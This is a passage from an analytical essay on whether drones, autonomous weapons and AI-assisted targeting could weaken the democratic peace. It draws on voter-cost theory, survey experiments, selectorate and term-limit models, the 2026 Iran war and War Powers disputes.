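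Margulies's figures also show that automating armies would remove little exposure to military service, because few people serve. American forces amount to about half a per cent of the population, and the average across all states and years is below 1 per cent. In his models, conscript and volunteer armies behave differently only once about 4 per cent of the population is in uniform, a level hardly any country sustains outside a major war. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and most of western Europe did so after the Cold War, yet these countries have remained at peace with each other. Peace between them therefore does not require mass military service, although service may once have been one of several causes that were each enough to maintain it.

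### Why casualty-averse democracies like drones

Sauer and Schörnig argue that the dislike of casualties, which Kant's followers count as a cause of peace, also attracts democracies to unmanned weapons. They say democratic governments want to fight wars cheaply, lose few of their own soldiers and obey the laws of war. Older ways of protecting soldiers meet one of these aims but compromise another. Heavy bombing keeps troops at a distance but kills civilians. In NATO's air war over the former Yugoslavia, pilots stayed high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. A drone seems to meet all three aims, since it costs less than a piloted aircraft, has nobody aboard, and can circle for hours until civilians have moved away.

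A leader without unmanned weapons can fall into what Schörnig calls the casualty trap, in which he halts operations to avoid further deaths and so never achieves what the earlier deaths were for. Unmanned weapons let him avoid this trap, but they also lead him to approve missions he would have refused if soldiers were at risk. Sauer and Schörnig give the American part in the 2011 Libya campaign as an example. The White House argued that it didn't need a vote in Congress because it was limited and put American troops at little risk.

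They also think the benefits won't last, and that a democracy that buys drones to save money and lives could eventually lose more of both. The savings were doubtful from the start, because keeping a single Predator or Reaper in operation could take as many as 170 people. Much of the technology is civilian, so rivals can copy it cheaply, and the inventors then have to spend more to stay ahead. Enemies who can't reach any soldiers may attack civilians in the drone owner's country instead.

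The argument is plausible, but the evidence in the article is thin. Its main statistic is that 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies. That is 71 per cent, but more than half of all states were democracies by the same standard, and democracies tend to be richer. Sauer and Schörnig answer that even rich states have to choose, and that in 2004 the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter, in favour of slower drones, but this is one decision by one army. Russia, China and Iran have since built large drone forces without needing to satisfy voters, so the special attraction for democracies may be weaker than it looked in 2012. Democratic leaders can still find drones a tempting way to use force even if dictators like them too, though Sauer and Schörnig claim this only for wars against non-democracies.

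### Caverley's voter and her tax bill

Sauer and Schörnig explain why leaders might welcome a war without casualties. Caverley argues that voters might want one too, even a wasteful one. His theory, which he calls cost distribution theory, is based on moral hazard, the economists' term for taking bigger risks when somebody else would bear the consequences.

The voter with the median income usually decides an election. She earns less than the mean because a few very rich people pull the mean up. If everyone pays the same rate of tax, she pays less than an equal share of whatever the government buys. She can't pass on the danger of a war that needs her or her children as soldiers, but if a war needs mostly equipment, richer taxpayers will cover much of her share of the cost.

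Suppose a war would bring each citizen benefits worth 800, and the voter earns 60 per cent of the mean income. The army can fight with soldiers or machines.

| | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average tax | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Risk of death, in money terms | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average cost per head | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| The voter's tax | 600 | 720 |
| The voter's total cost | 1,600 | 720 |
| Her gain or loss from the war | −800 | +80 |

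She opposes the war if it is fought with soldiers but favours it if it is fought with machines, even though it would then cost society 1,200 per head for a benefit of 800. If the war were going to happen anyway, using machines would save 800 per head. But she would have voted against it with soldiers, and now it goes ahead at an average loss of 400 per head.

In this example, voters would support the war only if incomes were unequal and machines did the fighting. Even a voter who paid no tax would reject a war fought with soldiers, because the risk alone would outweigh the benefit to her. If machines fought instead, a voter on the mean income would still reject the war because she would pay the full 1,200. Only voters with incomes below two-thirds of the mean would support it.

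The result may also not hold if the enemy can hit back. Damage worth 100 to each household would raise the voter's cost to 820, and she would oppose the war again. This is one reason the theory works best for what Caverley calls small wars, which a strong state chooses to fight against a much weaker opponent.

France's war in Algeria was an early case of a democracy substituting money and local recruits for some of its citizens' military service. Between the end of 1955 and 1957, the number of French troops there rose two and a half times, while spending on the war rose about eightfold. Exemptions spared much of the middle class, and local recruits did most of the work of holding the countryside. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French respondents named the conflict as the most important problem for France, while 9 per cent named it as the most important for themselves and their families.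 The United States has since taken this substitution much further. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its aircraft released about one weapon for every six people in the force. In the 2015 campaign in Iraq and Syria, they released roughly six and a half weapons for every soldier.

Caverley's statistical evidence is more direct. Across 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to want higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more likely to support using force. Democracies with equipment-heavy militaries were more likely to try to change the status quo by force, but he did not find this pattern among other states. He also notes that democracies took part in fewer than 15 per cent of new military interventions between 1960 and 1989 and in 43 per cent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because there were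 many more democracies by the 2000s.

### Objections to Caverley

Two years after the book appeared, four scholars debated it with its author in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016). They praised the evidence but doubted that the median voter has so much power or reasons in this way.

The tax assumption is easy to question. David Lake points out that the economic theory behind it, in which poorer voters use government to redistribute income, has done badly in studies of other policies. Sales and payroll taxes fall heavily on people with ordinary incomes, and the rich have other ways to get what they want from governments. In the worked example, if the voter's real share of the bill were 70 per cent of the average instead of 60, she would pay 840 and oppose the war. Caverley answers that defence resembles insurance, which middle-class voters tend to support,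 and that the federal taxes that fund the American military are among the most progressive in the world.

Elizabeth Saunders doubts that voters push for wars. Most of them pay little attention to foreign policy and take their opinions from politicians they trust, so polls showing support for a war may only reflect what leaders have told them. Caverley distinguishes a weak version of his theory, in which voters with nothing at stake let the government do as it likes, from a strong one, in which they demand action. He prefers the strong version, but Saunders finds the weak one more plausible. If voters merely stop caring, as in the weak version, aggressive leaders will start more wars and cautious leaders won't, so democracies' behaviour will become more varied without necessarily becoming more warlike.

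Christopher Coyne adds that companies and agencies shape what voters want and what the military buys. Lobbying by the manufacturer Northrop Grumman helped keep one version of the Global Hawk drone in production after people in the Air Force suggested dropping it. Pascal Vennesson objects that psychologists have found that people don't calculate this way, and that Caverley picks historical evidence that suits him. Caverley "cheerfully" pleads guilty to the second charge. He says he wanted to show how the theory could make sense of hard cases, and never meant it to explain them completely.

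His best reply is to Saunders and Coyne. He argues that even if politicians and lobbyists start the wars, politicians who face elections still need to keep voters content, which is easier when no soldiers die. Fewer military deaths would then make aggression easier even if the median voter never thinks about it. This version of his argument assumes much less about voters and is the one that deserves serious attention.

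Lake writes that this argument "does not overturn – nor even challenge" the democratic peace. He says dictators can also pass on the costs of war, by taxing the poor or forcing them into the army, and he expects autocracies to remain more aggressive than democracies. Caverley agrees that his work does not challenge the dyadic finding that democracies rarely fight each other. He regards it as further evidence against the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful in general, and he considers peace between democracies of little relevance to the wars the great powers were fighting.

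The worked example shows why Lake is right, but also the limits of his reassurance. Caverley deliberately leaves the benefits of war out of his theory and assumes that everyone gets the same. But voters may see far less to gain from attacking a fellow democracy. If such a war were worth only 300 to the voter, she would reject it both with the danger to soldiers (at 1,600) and without it (at 720). Removing that danger changes her mind only about wars worth between 720 and 1,600, and the theory gives no reason to think that wars against democracies fall in that range. Nor does it explain why voters in a strong democracy would spare a weak one if they wanted something from it.

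### What people say about wars without soldiers

Polls can test whether war is more popular when it puts fewer of a country's own troops at risk. In a June 2014 survey that Walsh and Schulzke cite, 56 per cent of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State, the militant group that seized much of Iraq and Syria that year, and 38 per cent opposed them. Support for strikes by piloted aircraft was 13 points lower, at 43 per cent, with 51 per cent opposed.

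By September the group had publicly executed an American journalist, and 71 per cent of Americans favoured air strikes in Iraq, while 39 per cent favoured sending ground troops. Support for air strikes in general was 28 points higher than support for piloted strikes had been in June, though the comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently. Events over the summer seem to have raised support about twice as much as removing the pilot did.

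We can't tell from polls like these why people prefer drones. They may care about the pilots, or they may think that drones are more accurate. Walsh and Schulzke therefore ran experiments about drones that people still flew remotely. In one, participants read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. They were randomly assigned a version that described an attack by drones, by piloted aircraft or by American paratroopers. In the drone version, no American personnel would be at risk. In the piloted version, the militants probably had no weapons that could reach the planes. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale and estimated how likely it was to succeed and to kill American troops or civilians. Walsh and Schulzke ran the same test on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and on 1,202 people from an online labour market. They registered their hypotheses in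 advance.

Removing the risk raised support only modestly. Many people backed the attack whoever was to carry it out, and support was slightly higher for drones than for paratroopers, partly because people expected fewer military deaths. In a separate experiment that varied several features of an attack together, the advantage of drones was moderate, about as large as the gap in support between men and women or the effect of better odds of success. The aim of the operation mattered about as much as the weapon. Fighting terrorism was the most popular aim and humanitarian intervention the least. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones are unlikely to increase support for military operations radically.

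The Yemen story probably understates how much removing risk could raise support. It described a terrorist group that had recently tried to bomb an American airliner, and participants read it soon after attacks inspired by the Islamic State in the United States, France and Belgium. When nearly everybody already approves, using a safer weapon can't raise support much. The effect could be larger for an unpopular war. But the three versions differed in more than risk. Paratroopers also suggest a bigger commitment and a chance of getting stuck, which may account for some of the small difference in support.

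Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger could also make people less willing to fight without them. Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro argued in 1996 that each war with fewer casualties lowers the number people will accept in the next. If they are right, a public used to strikes that risk none of its own soldiers would turn more quickly against any war that needed them, including a defensive one. Automation would then raise support for some wars and lower it for others. The drone experiments don't test this, because each participant judged a single attack.

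A remotely controlled weapon keeps its operator out of danger, and an autonomous one also makes decisions the operator would otherwise make. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative American sample that varied how much a weapon decides for itself. They measured support for using force, trust in the weapon, and how much people blame its operator when a mistake kills civilians. More autonomy hardly changed how reliable people thought the weapon was, but it lowered both what the researchers call interpersonal trust and the blame placed on the operator. Drone operators are far from the fighting whether or not the weapon is autonomous, so these results show the effects of delegating decisions but very little about the effects of removing risk. They also raise a possible problem for democratic control,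 because people who blame the operator less might not blame anyone else more.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the widest recent evidence, from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

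A person's general opinion of AI best predicted approval. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more approval of its military uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines that kill by themselves was almost unrelated to overall approval, although it went with lower ratings of the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, perhaps because they expect rivals to build it anyway. If these patterns are causal, which one survey can't establish, public resistance to automated armies could weaken simply because people find AI useful at work and at home.

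Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in approval, even though the sample included China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a similar result from an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the danger of hitting the wrong target affected people in much the same way in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Citizens of democracies do not seem to have a special aversion to these weapons that would hold their governments back.

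Rating a weapon as appropriate is different from supporting a war, and Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about any particular war or vary the danger to soldiers. A vignette like Walsh and Schulzke's comes closer to measuring support for war, but it leaves out most of what happens in politics. Everyone reads the same facts, with no opposition party to dispute them and no months of bad news. Respondents judge one strike, when the greater danger may be a long series of strikes that nobody votes on. The vignette also can't show what leaders would do with the extra support. Research on conscription found a consistent effect on opinion but no matching effect on the disputes that governments started.

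The choice of enemy also limits these studies, and this is the most important limit for the democratic peace. Walsh and Schulzke's participants considered an attack on terrorists. The four-country experiment compared a terrorist group with an aggressive state and found no significant difference in support for autonomous weapons. Participants in both studies were never asked about attacking another democracy. An experiment that varied both the danger to soldiers and the enemy's form of government could show whether voters spare democracies because war is dangerous or because they see no good reason to attack them.

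## Leaders who can be voted out

Citizens who dislike a war usually can't stop it themselves, but in a democracy they can remove the leader who started it. Accountability means both citizens' ability to remove a leader for a decision and the leader's fear of removal before making it. Punishment after a war comes too late to prevent that war, so only the fear can prevent it.

Leaders may not fear voters even where voters punish them severely. A leader who can't run again has no election of his own to lose. One who expects a quick victory may feel safe, then lose the next election because the war drags on. AI could therefore weaken accountability as a cause of peace if it makes wars look easier to win than they are, even if voters keep their full power to remove leaders.

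### Why leaders who need many supporters choose their wars carefully

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, explain peace between democracies by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator may need a few generals and officials, while an elected leader needs a large share of the voters.

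*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of why it matters how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A leader has $1,000, which could pay for something worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs a hundred, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public benefit. Leaders who need large coalitions therefore keep power mainly through policies that work for everybody.

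A dictator's supporters also have a reason to stay loyal when policy fails. If a challenger needs only ten of a thousand potential supporters, someone who helps him take power has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place among the ten. In a democracy where a leader needs about half the voters, the chance is about half, so changing sides is much less risky.

Suppose a leader at war has 100 units to spend. He must spend 50 on the war and can either spend the other 50 on it too or give them to his supporters. Ten supporters would get 5 units each, while a million voters would get only 0.00005 each.

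Suppose too that victory is worth 15 units to every citizen, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of what the two sides spend. If the enemy spends 50, spending a second 50 raises the leader's chance from 50 to 67 per cent, which is worth 2.5 units to each citizen. The ten supporters would rather have their 5 units each, so the dictator spends 50 on the war. The million voters would rather have the better chance of winning, so the elected leader spends 100.

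The elected leader also has more to fear from defeat, since he can't buy back a million voters. If losing would hurt him three times as much as winning would help him, he should attack only with at least a 75 per cent chance of victory. His chances depend on both the size and the government of his opponent:

| Opponent | What it spends on the war | The democracy's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
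| Democracy of equal size | 100 | 50% |
| Autocracy of equal size | 50 | 67% |
| Democracy half the size | 50 | 67% |
| Autocracy half the size | 25 | 80% |

Only the small autocracy is a tempting target. Two equal democracies leave each other alone because each would face an opponent that fights as hard as it can, and they can't both have a 75 per cent chance of winning. This explains why democracies attack weak autocracies but not each other, without assuming that they share values or trust each other. In this account, their leaders object only to wars they might lose.

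The theory predicts much less protection for a very small democracy. One with a quarter of the attacker's resources could spend only 25 units, and the attacker's chance of winning would again be 80 per cent. Its leader would probably give in to a demand rather than fight a war he expected to lose. That would count as peace in statistics on war, although the stronger democracy got what it wanted by threatening force.

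Democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815, as one would expect if elected leaders choose their wars carefully and try hard to win them. But *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) offers a simpler explanation: democracies fight alongside larger and more powerful groups of allies. An experiment described in Peace Science Digest fits the theory about elected leaders more closely. In a war game between fictitious countries, players leading democracies were more reluctant to enter difficult wars, which could cost them re-election, and outspent the autocrats when they did fight. This shows that people respond to such incentives when an experimenter sets them up, but real leaders are also influenced by ideologies, advisers and bad information.

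In other statistical tests, leaders with large coalitions were choosier about wars than about disputes short of war. If so, this would help explain why the democratic peace is much clearer for wars than for lesser disputes.

### What happens when a leader can't run again

Term limits allow a more direct test of whether leaders fear voters. A president in his final term governs the same country under the same constitution as in his first, but he cannot run for re-election.

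*Democratic peace and electoral accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) collected the term limits of 177 countries between 1816 and 2001 and combined them with data on conflicts between states. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) used these data to estimate how likely different pairs of countries were to have a militarised dispute in a given year, controlling for distance, common borders, alliances, the military balance and the presence of a major power.

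| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.63% |
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a leader in a first term and able to run again | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a leader who can't run again | 0.53% |

One study found that two democracies were about as likely to have a dispute with each other as two autocracies were when one of the democratic leaders couldn't run again. It concluded that electoral accountability is the main reason for the democratic peace.

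Countries with term limits differ from countries without them in many ways, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.53 per cent could have other causes. The gap between first and last terms is better evidence, because both sets of terms come from mostly the same countries. But leaders in a second term are also older and more experienced, and have already won two elections, which may make them bolder whether or not they can run again.

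These figures also include all disputes, not only wars. Wars between democracies are almost unknown, even though some democracies have had leaders who couldn't run again. The fear of losing office may therefore keep democracies out of disputes, while something else stops the disputes they do have from becoming wars. But wars are so rare that their absence under final-term leaders could also be luck.

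Conconi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which two countries of equal strength face each other repeatedly. Each could gain by attacking first, but both lose if they end up fighting. Leaders bear only part of the losses from war, so they are more willing to fight than their citizens.

Suppose each country has wealth of 100. A surprise attack would seize 30 from the other country, and fighting destroys 20 of a country's own wealth each term of office. The leader feels only half of that destruction.

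- **The gain from attacking.** The leader gets 30 and feels a cost of 10, so he is ahead by 20.
- **The loss from later fighting.** The victim fights back from then on, which costs the attacker 10 in every later term. If each term matters to him half as much as the one before, all of these losses together count as 10 today. A dictator would therefore attack.
- **The loss of office.** Suppose that voters would remove an elected leader for attacking, and that another term is worth 30 to him, which counts as 15 today. His total loss is now 25, and he keeps the peace.

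A leader in his final term can't lose the 15, so he makes the same choice as the dictator. Peace also needs restraint on both sides, because even a peaceful leader will fight if he expects an attack. One dictator or one final-term president is enough to put a pair of countries at risk of war, so the model predicts that democracies will be peaceful only towards each other, and only when both leaders can run again.

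Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, got a similar result by looking at which country started each dispute. In 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000, reaching a final term made a leader over 50 per cent more likely to start a conflict.

Zeigler and colleagues also found that leaders who could run again were much more likely to start a conflict during a recession, perhaps to distract voters or to gain from a rally effect, the rise in a leader's support at the start of a war or crisis. Recessions made no such difference to leaders in their final terms. They cite an earlier study of the United States from 1953 to 1988, which found that the probability of war roughly doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent, in years when the economy was in recession and the president could run again. Elections seem to make leaders less likely to start conflicts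 on average, but a leader who is already likely to lose office has less to fear from a failed war and more to gain from a successful one.

### How AI would change a leader's calculation

The conflict data behind the term-limits studies end by 2001, when armed drones were barely in use, so the effects of AI have to be inferred from the models. In the theory of winning coalitions, AI could matter by making wars easier to win, by reducing the resources a country has to mobilise, or by reducing the votes leaders lose when a war fails.

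Suppose AI doubles what one democracy's forces achieve per unit of spending, and no other country has comparable AI. Its chance of beating a democracy half its size rises from 67 to 80 per cent, which is enough for its leader to attack. Its chance against a democracy of equal size rises from 50 to 67 per cent, which is still too low. If every country gets the same AI, the chances return to those in the table. In this theory, a large lead for one democracy threatens its peace with other democracies, though a weaker democracy might still avoid war by making concessions.

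Leaders act on their own estimate of their chances, and nobody knows how well a new weapon works until it has been used against a capable enemy. If two equal democracies each believed that their own AI tripled their strength and that the other's added nothing, each would put its chance of victory at 75 per cent. Both would think it safe to attack, and at least one would be badly wrong. Overconfidence seems to me the most plausible way that AI might lead one democracy to attack an equal, because it requires no change in voters or institutions.

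A smaller need for mobilisation would mostly affect relations with autocracies. Democracies have an advantage in the example because a dictator must choose between spending on his army and spending on his supporters. Suppose that automated factories and weapons let any country reach full strength for 50 units, and that spending more adds little. The dictator could then have a full-strength army and still give his supporters the other 50 units. The chance that a democracy with the same resources would beat him would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. Autocracies would have less reason to fear democracies, and democracies would have less reason to attack them. The odds in a war between two democracies would stay the same.

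The theory would suffer most if leaders lost fewer votes after a defeat. The leader insisted on a 75 per cent chance of winning because defeat would hurt him three times as much as victory would help. If losing some machines abroad lost him so few votes that defeat hurt only as much as victory helped, he would accept any chance above 50 per cent. A democracy half the size would then become a target without any change in the military balance, and his expected gain from a war against an equal would match his expected loss.

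Zwald and colleagues found that operators of more autonomous weapons receive less blame, which is slight evidence that blame might weaken in this way. But a president chooses to use the weapon rather than operating it, and voters may well hold him responsible for that choice.

The model by Conconi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If fighting destroyed only 5 units of wealth each term instead of 20, the leader would bear 2.5 of them and gain 27.5 overall by attacking. The later fighting would count as a loss of 2.5 and the lost office as 15, for a total of 17.5. Since the gain is larger, even a leader who could run again would attack. Voters would have to threaten him with a much larger loss to deter him, although the war would give them less reason to be angry.

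But a fall in damage from 20 to 5 is much easier to imagine in a war against a weak country than in one between two well-armed democracies. A leader has most reason to hope that failure will do him little harm when the enemy is weak and can't reach his country's territory.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI to help choose targets. The war challenges the idea that elections make leaders cautious, because an elected president began it without majority support and his party then suffered politically for it. Since Iran is not a democracy, the war tests only the monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful in general, not the dyadic claim, that they rarely fight each other.

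Presidents have often gained from a rally effect. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, note that approval of George H. W. Bush rose by 30 points after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and approval of his son rose by 39 points after the attacks of September 2001. They reviewed American polls from the first two months of the Iran war and found no rally to majority support. In an early Fox News poll, people were evenly split on the military action, while 41 per cent were in favour in a CNN poll. After the first week, support was in the 30s in most polls. By late July, 30 per cent supported the war and 60 per cent opposed it in a Quinnipiac poll.

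Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports, and fuel prices rose. In late March, 66 per cent of Americans expected petrol prices to get worse, and 56 per cent expected the war to hurt their own finances. Ramsay and Gallagher argue that prices were only part of the reason for opposition to the war. At the start, only 27 per cent thought the government had tried hard enough at diplomacy, and a week later 59 per cent said Iran had not been an imminent military threat.

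Casualties probably added to the discontent. President Trump's approval rating had been flat for several months when it began to fall again in late July, after heavier strikes by both sides had killed several Americans. His tariffs and immigration policy were also unpopular, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the deaths. The American death toll was 23 by late November, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

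That is very few deaths for nine months of war, yet the war was not politically safe. It is therefore evidence against the idea that leaders can escape blame just by keeping casualties low, at least when the enemy can disrupt the world's oil supply. Voters could see the price of fuel whether or not they knew anyone who was fighting, and automated weapons would not have protected them from it.

Still, the war might not have started if it had needed an invasion. In a March poll, 33 per cent of Americans favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran and 39 per cent opposed them. Only 12 per cent favoured sending ground troops, and 62 per cent were against it. Given these figures, a president could hope that voters would tolerate a bombing campaign, but hardly an invasion.

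Members of Congress face elections too, and some of them turned against the war before the election. The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) reports that in June four Republican senators joined Democrats to pass a resolution telling the president to withdraw, by 50 votes to 48, but it did not have the force of law. AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 220 to 204 in September to halt the war, though a presidential veto was likely. The Senate refused to do the same later that month, when fuel prices were already upsetting the election campaign, according to AP's *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war* (2026). In November, after the election, the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 votes to 48.

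Voters punished the president's party heavily in the elections of 3 November, giving Democrats their largest majorities in both chambers since at least 2008. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,705 adults a few days later, 71 per cent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the war, including 51 per cent of Republicans, and Trump's approval rating was 32 per cent (The Jerusalem Post, *Poll shows most Americans want US-Iran war to end*).

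So punishment followed, but the prospect of it had not prevented the war. Term limits may help explain why. Trump's party could lose its majority in Congress, but he had no further term to lose because the Constitution bars him from running again. Conconi and colleagues found that leaders in this position are as prone to disputes as autocrats.

Another explanation is that he expected to win quickly. Ramsay and Gallagher write that his administration had dismissed the possibility that Iran would close the strait, because Iran had never closed it. In that case he may have cared about the election but misjudged the war. In the theory of winning coalitions, leaders choose wars they expect to win, so the need to win doesn't stop a leader whose expectations are wrong. The two explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from one war how much each contributed.

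We also can't isolate the effect of AI from one war, because that would require comparing it with a similar war fought without AI. The United States also fought long, unpopular wars against weaker opponents in Vietnam and Iraq, before the AI systems of 2026 existed. Fear of voters did not prevent this war, but it may have prevented others, and wars that never happened don't appear in any list of wars.

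Voters punished Trump's party in the election, but this did not quickly end the war. Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, reports that Trump accepted that the war had contributed to his party's losses but said the war would continue. Congress can put pressure on him but can't end the war on its own. Voters also seem reluctant to see him removed early. In the November poll, 42 per cent said an attempt by the new Congress to impeach him would be bad for the country, and 33 per cent said it would be good.

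On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to force an end to the American naval blockade of their ports. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

The election may do more to restrain later presidents, who will know what happened to the Republicans in 2026. But a president who wants to use force could decide that the mistake was attacking a country that could raise fuel prices, and choose a target without that power.

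## Legislatures, law and oversight when no soldiers are at risk

Voters punished the president's party for the Iran war eight months after it began. Legislators, judges and opposition parties can act much sooner. A leader faces an institutional constraint when someone else can delay, refuse or expose a use of force.

Constraints of this kind might explain why democracies avoid fighting each other in particular. If two governments must each wait for parliament to debate and vote before attacking, both have time to settle the dispute, and neither needs to strike first for fear of a surprise attack. An autocrat can attack without this delay, so a democracy facing one may decide to strike first. This explanation assumes that democracies are slow to attack, which Rosato doubted. However, Hegre and colleagues did find that checks by other branches of government play some role.

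### What an opposition needs in order to object

Potter and Baum (2014) argue in *In democracies an effective media and opposition are both needed* that elections alone do little to constrain leaders in foreign policy, because most voters pay little attention to it and know far less than the government. Opposition parties have to notice a blunder and want to publicise it, and mass media have to bring it to the public's attention. If either is missing, they argue, an elected leader is nearly as free as an autocrat.

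They tested this on militarised disputes between 1965 and 1999, measuring how often the target responded with a threat or force of its own. They measured opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, which gives larger parties more weight. Two equal parties count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.2. They measured media access by televisions per thousand people. When a state with many parties started a dispute, its target was less likely to respond in kind if the state had more televisions per person. Among states with few parties, televisions made no difference.

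The pattern fits the theory, but the number of televisions also reflects a country's wealth, and countries with many parties usually have coalition governments, where a partner can block a war without informing the public. The test is also limited to how opponents react to a democracy's threats and doesn't show how often its leaders start wars. Baum and Potter extend the argument to decisions to join or avoid a war in *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015). The United States, which has two large parties, is one of the less constrained democracies by their measure of opposition.

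In *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk* (2016), Potter warned that unmanned vehicles bring "less visibility and, accordingly, less accountability". His other three trends were armies with weaker ties to voters, unfamiliar enemies such as terrorist groups, and growing presidential power. Despite the title, he mostly defended the monadic claim, and he offered no data on technology.

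Besides reducing casualties, unmanned weapons may keep voters and opposition parties from learning of an operation, which leaves the opposition unable to object to it. Newspapers hear about a soldier's death from the family and home town, even if the government would rather they didn't, but a government can often keep the loss of a drone secret.

### The sixty-day clock

The American War Powers Resolution is the clearest legal example of a constraint that may depend on soldiers being in danger. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto in 1973, the year he bombed Cambodia despite strong opposition in Congress. Its main mechanism has three steps.

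1. If the president sends armed forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, he must report this to Congress within 48 hours.
2. The report starts a clock of 60 days.
3. If Congress has not declared war or authorised the operation when the time runs out, the president must withdraw the forces from hostilities.

The clock allows Congress to end a war by doing nothing. The original law also let the two houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but most lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that power unconstitutional. To order a withdrawal, Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, a president who accepts the clock needs the support of 218 representatives and 51 senators to continue a war. If the clock doesn't apply, he needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives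 to sustain his veto.

Congress often votes neither to authorise a military campaign nor to end it. Dickinson (2018), in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, recounts that in 1999 the House of Representatives tied 213–213 on authorising air strikes against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and also rejected a demand to withdraw. The bombing lasted 78 days. President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised it by funding it, although the War Powers Resolution rules out inferring authorisation from funding. In June 2011 the House voted 295–123 against authorising the air campaign in Libya and 265–148 against ending it within fifteen days. A deadlock like this ends a war if the Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities applies, but otherwise allows it to continue.

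A great deal therefore depends on the word "hostilities", and Congress never defined it.

### Libya in 2011 and the boats in 2025

American operations in Libya passed their sixtieth day on 20 May 2011 without congressional authorisation. A month later the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee why they could continue. He said Congress had deliberately left the term "hostilities" vague. In 1975 the executive branch had told Congress that it took the term to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units.

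Koh argued that Libya fell short of this because of four circumstances in combination. American forces were only supporting a NATO mission carrying out a UN Security Council resolution. They had suffered no casualties and were unlikely to suffer many. Without ground troops, there was little risk of escalation. The American violence was modest, consisting of strikes on air defences and a limited number of Predator drone strikes. He added that his answer might have been different if any of the four had been missing, and he asked Congress to authorise the operation anyway.

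His best argument was that Congress wrote the law after Vietnam because it feared a president could entangle troops in a war that it could not then stop. A president can end a drone campaign overnight without stranding anyone, but he may also feel less pressure to end it. According to Dickinson, unmanned aircraft carried out 145 strikes in Libya, almost half the American total, over about seven months, and kept flying patrols after NATO had declared the conflict over.

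The second case began on 2 September 2025, when the United States started bombing boats that it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and later the Pacific. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* counts 15 strikes and 65 deaths by 2 November, the day before the War Powers deadline. The White House had reported the first strike to Congress, as the law requires for hostilities, but as the deadline approached it decided that the strikes were not hostilities.

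A senior official told reporters that the War Powers Resolution applies to placing American service members in harm's way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official said that unmanned aircraft were carrying out most of the strikes, and that the ships launching them were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone.

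Koh's argument depended on four circumstances, while the 2025 argument depends on only one, the lack of danger to Americans. The boat strikes had no UN mandate and no allies in the lead. More importantly, Koh's argument set some limit on violence, since a campaign as heavy as the one over Kosovo would have failed his fourth test. If danger to Americans is the only test, a president could bomb for years and kill any number of foreigners, as long as the people being bombed could not hit back. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had opposed the Obama administration's position on Libya, but in 2025 its head presented the new argument to lawmakers.

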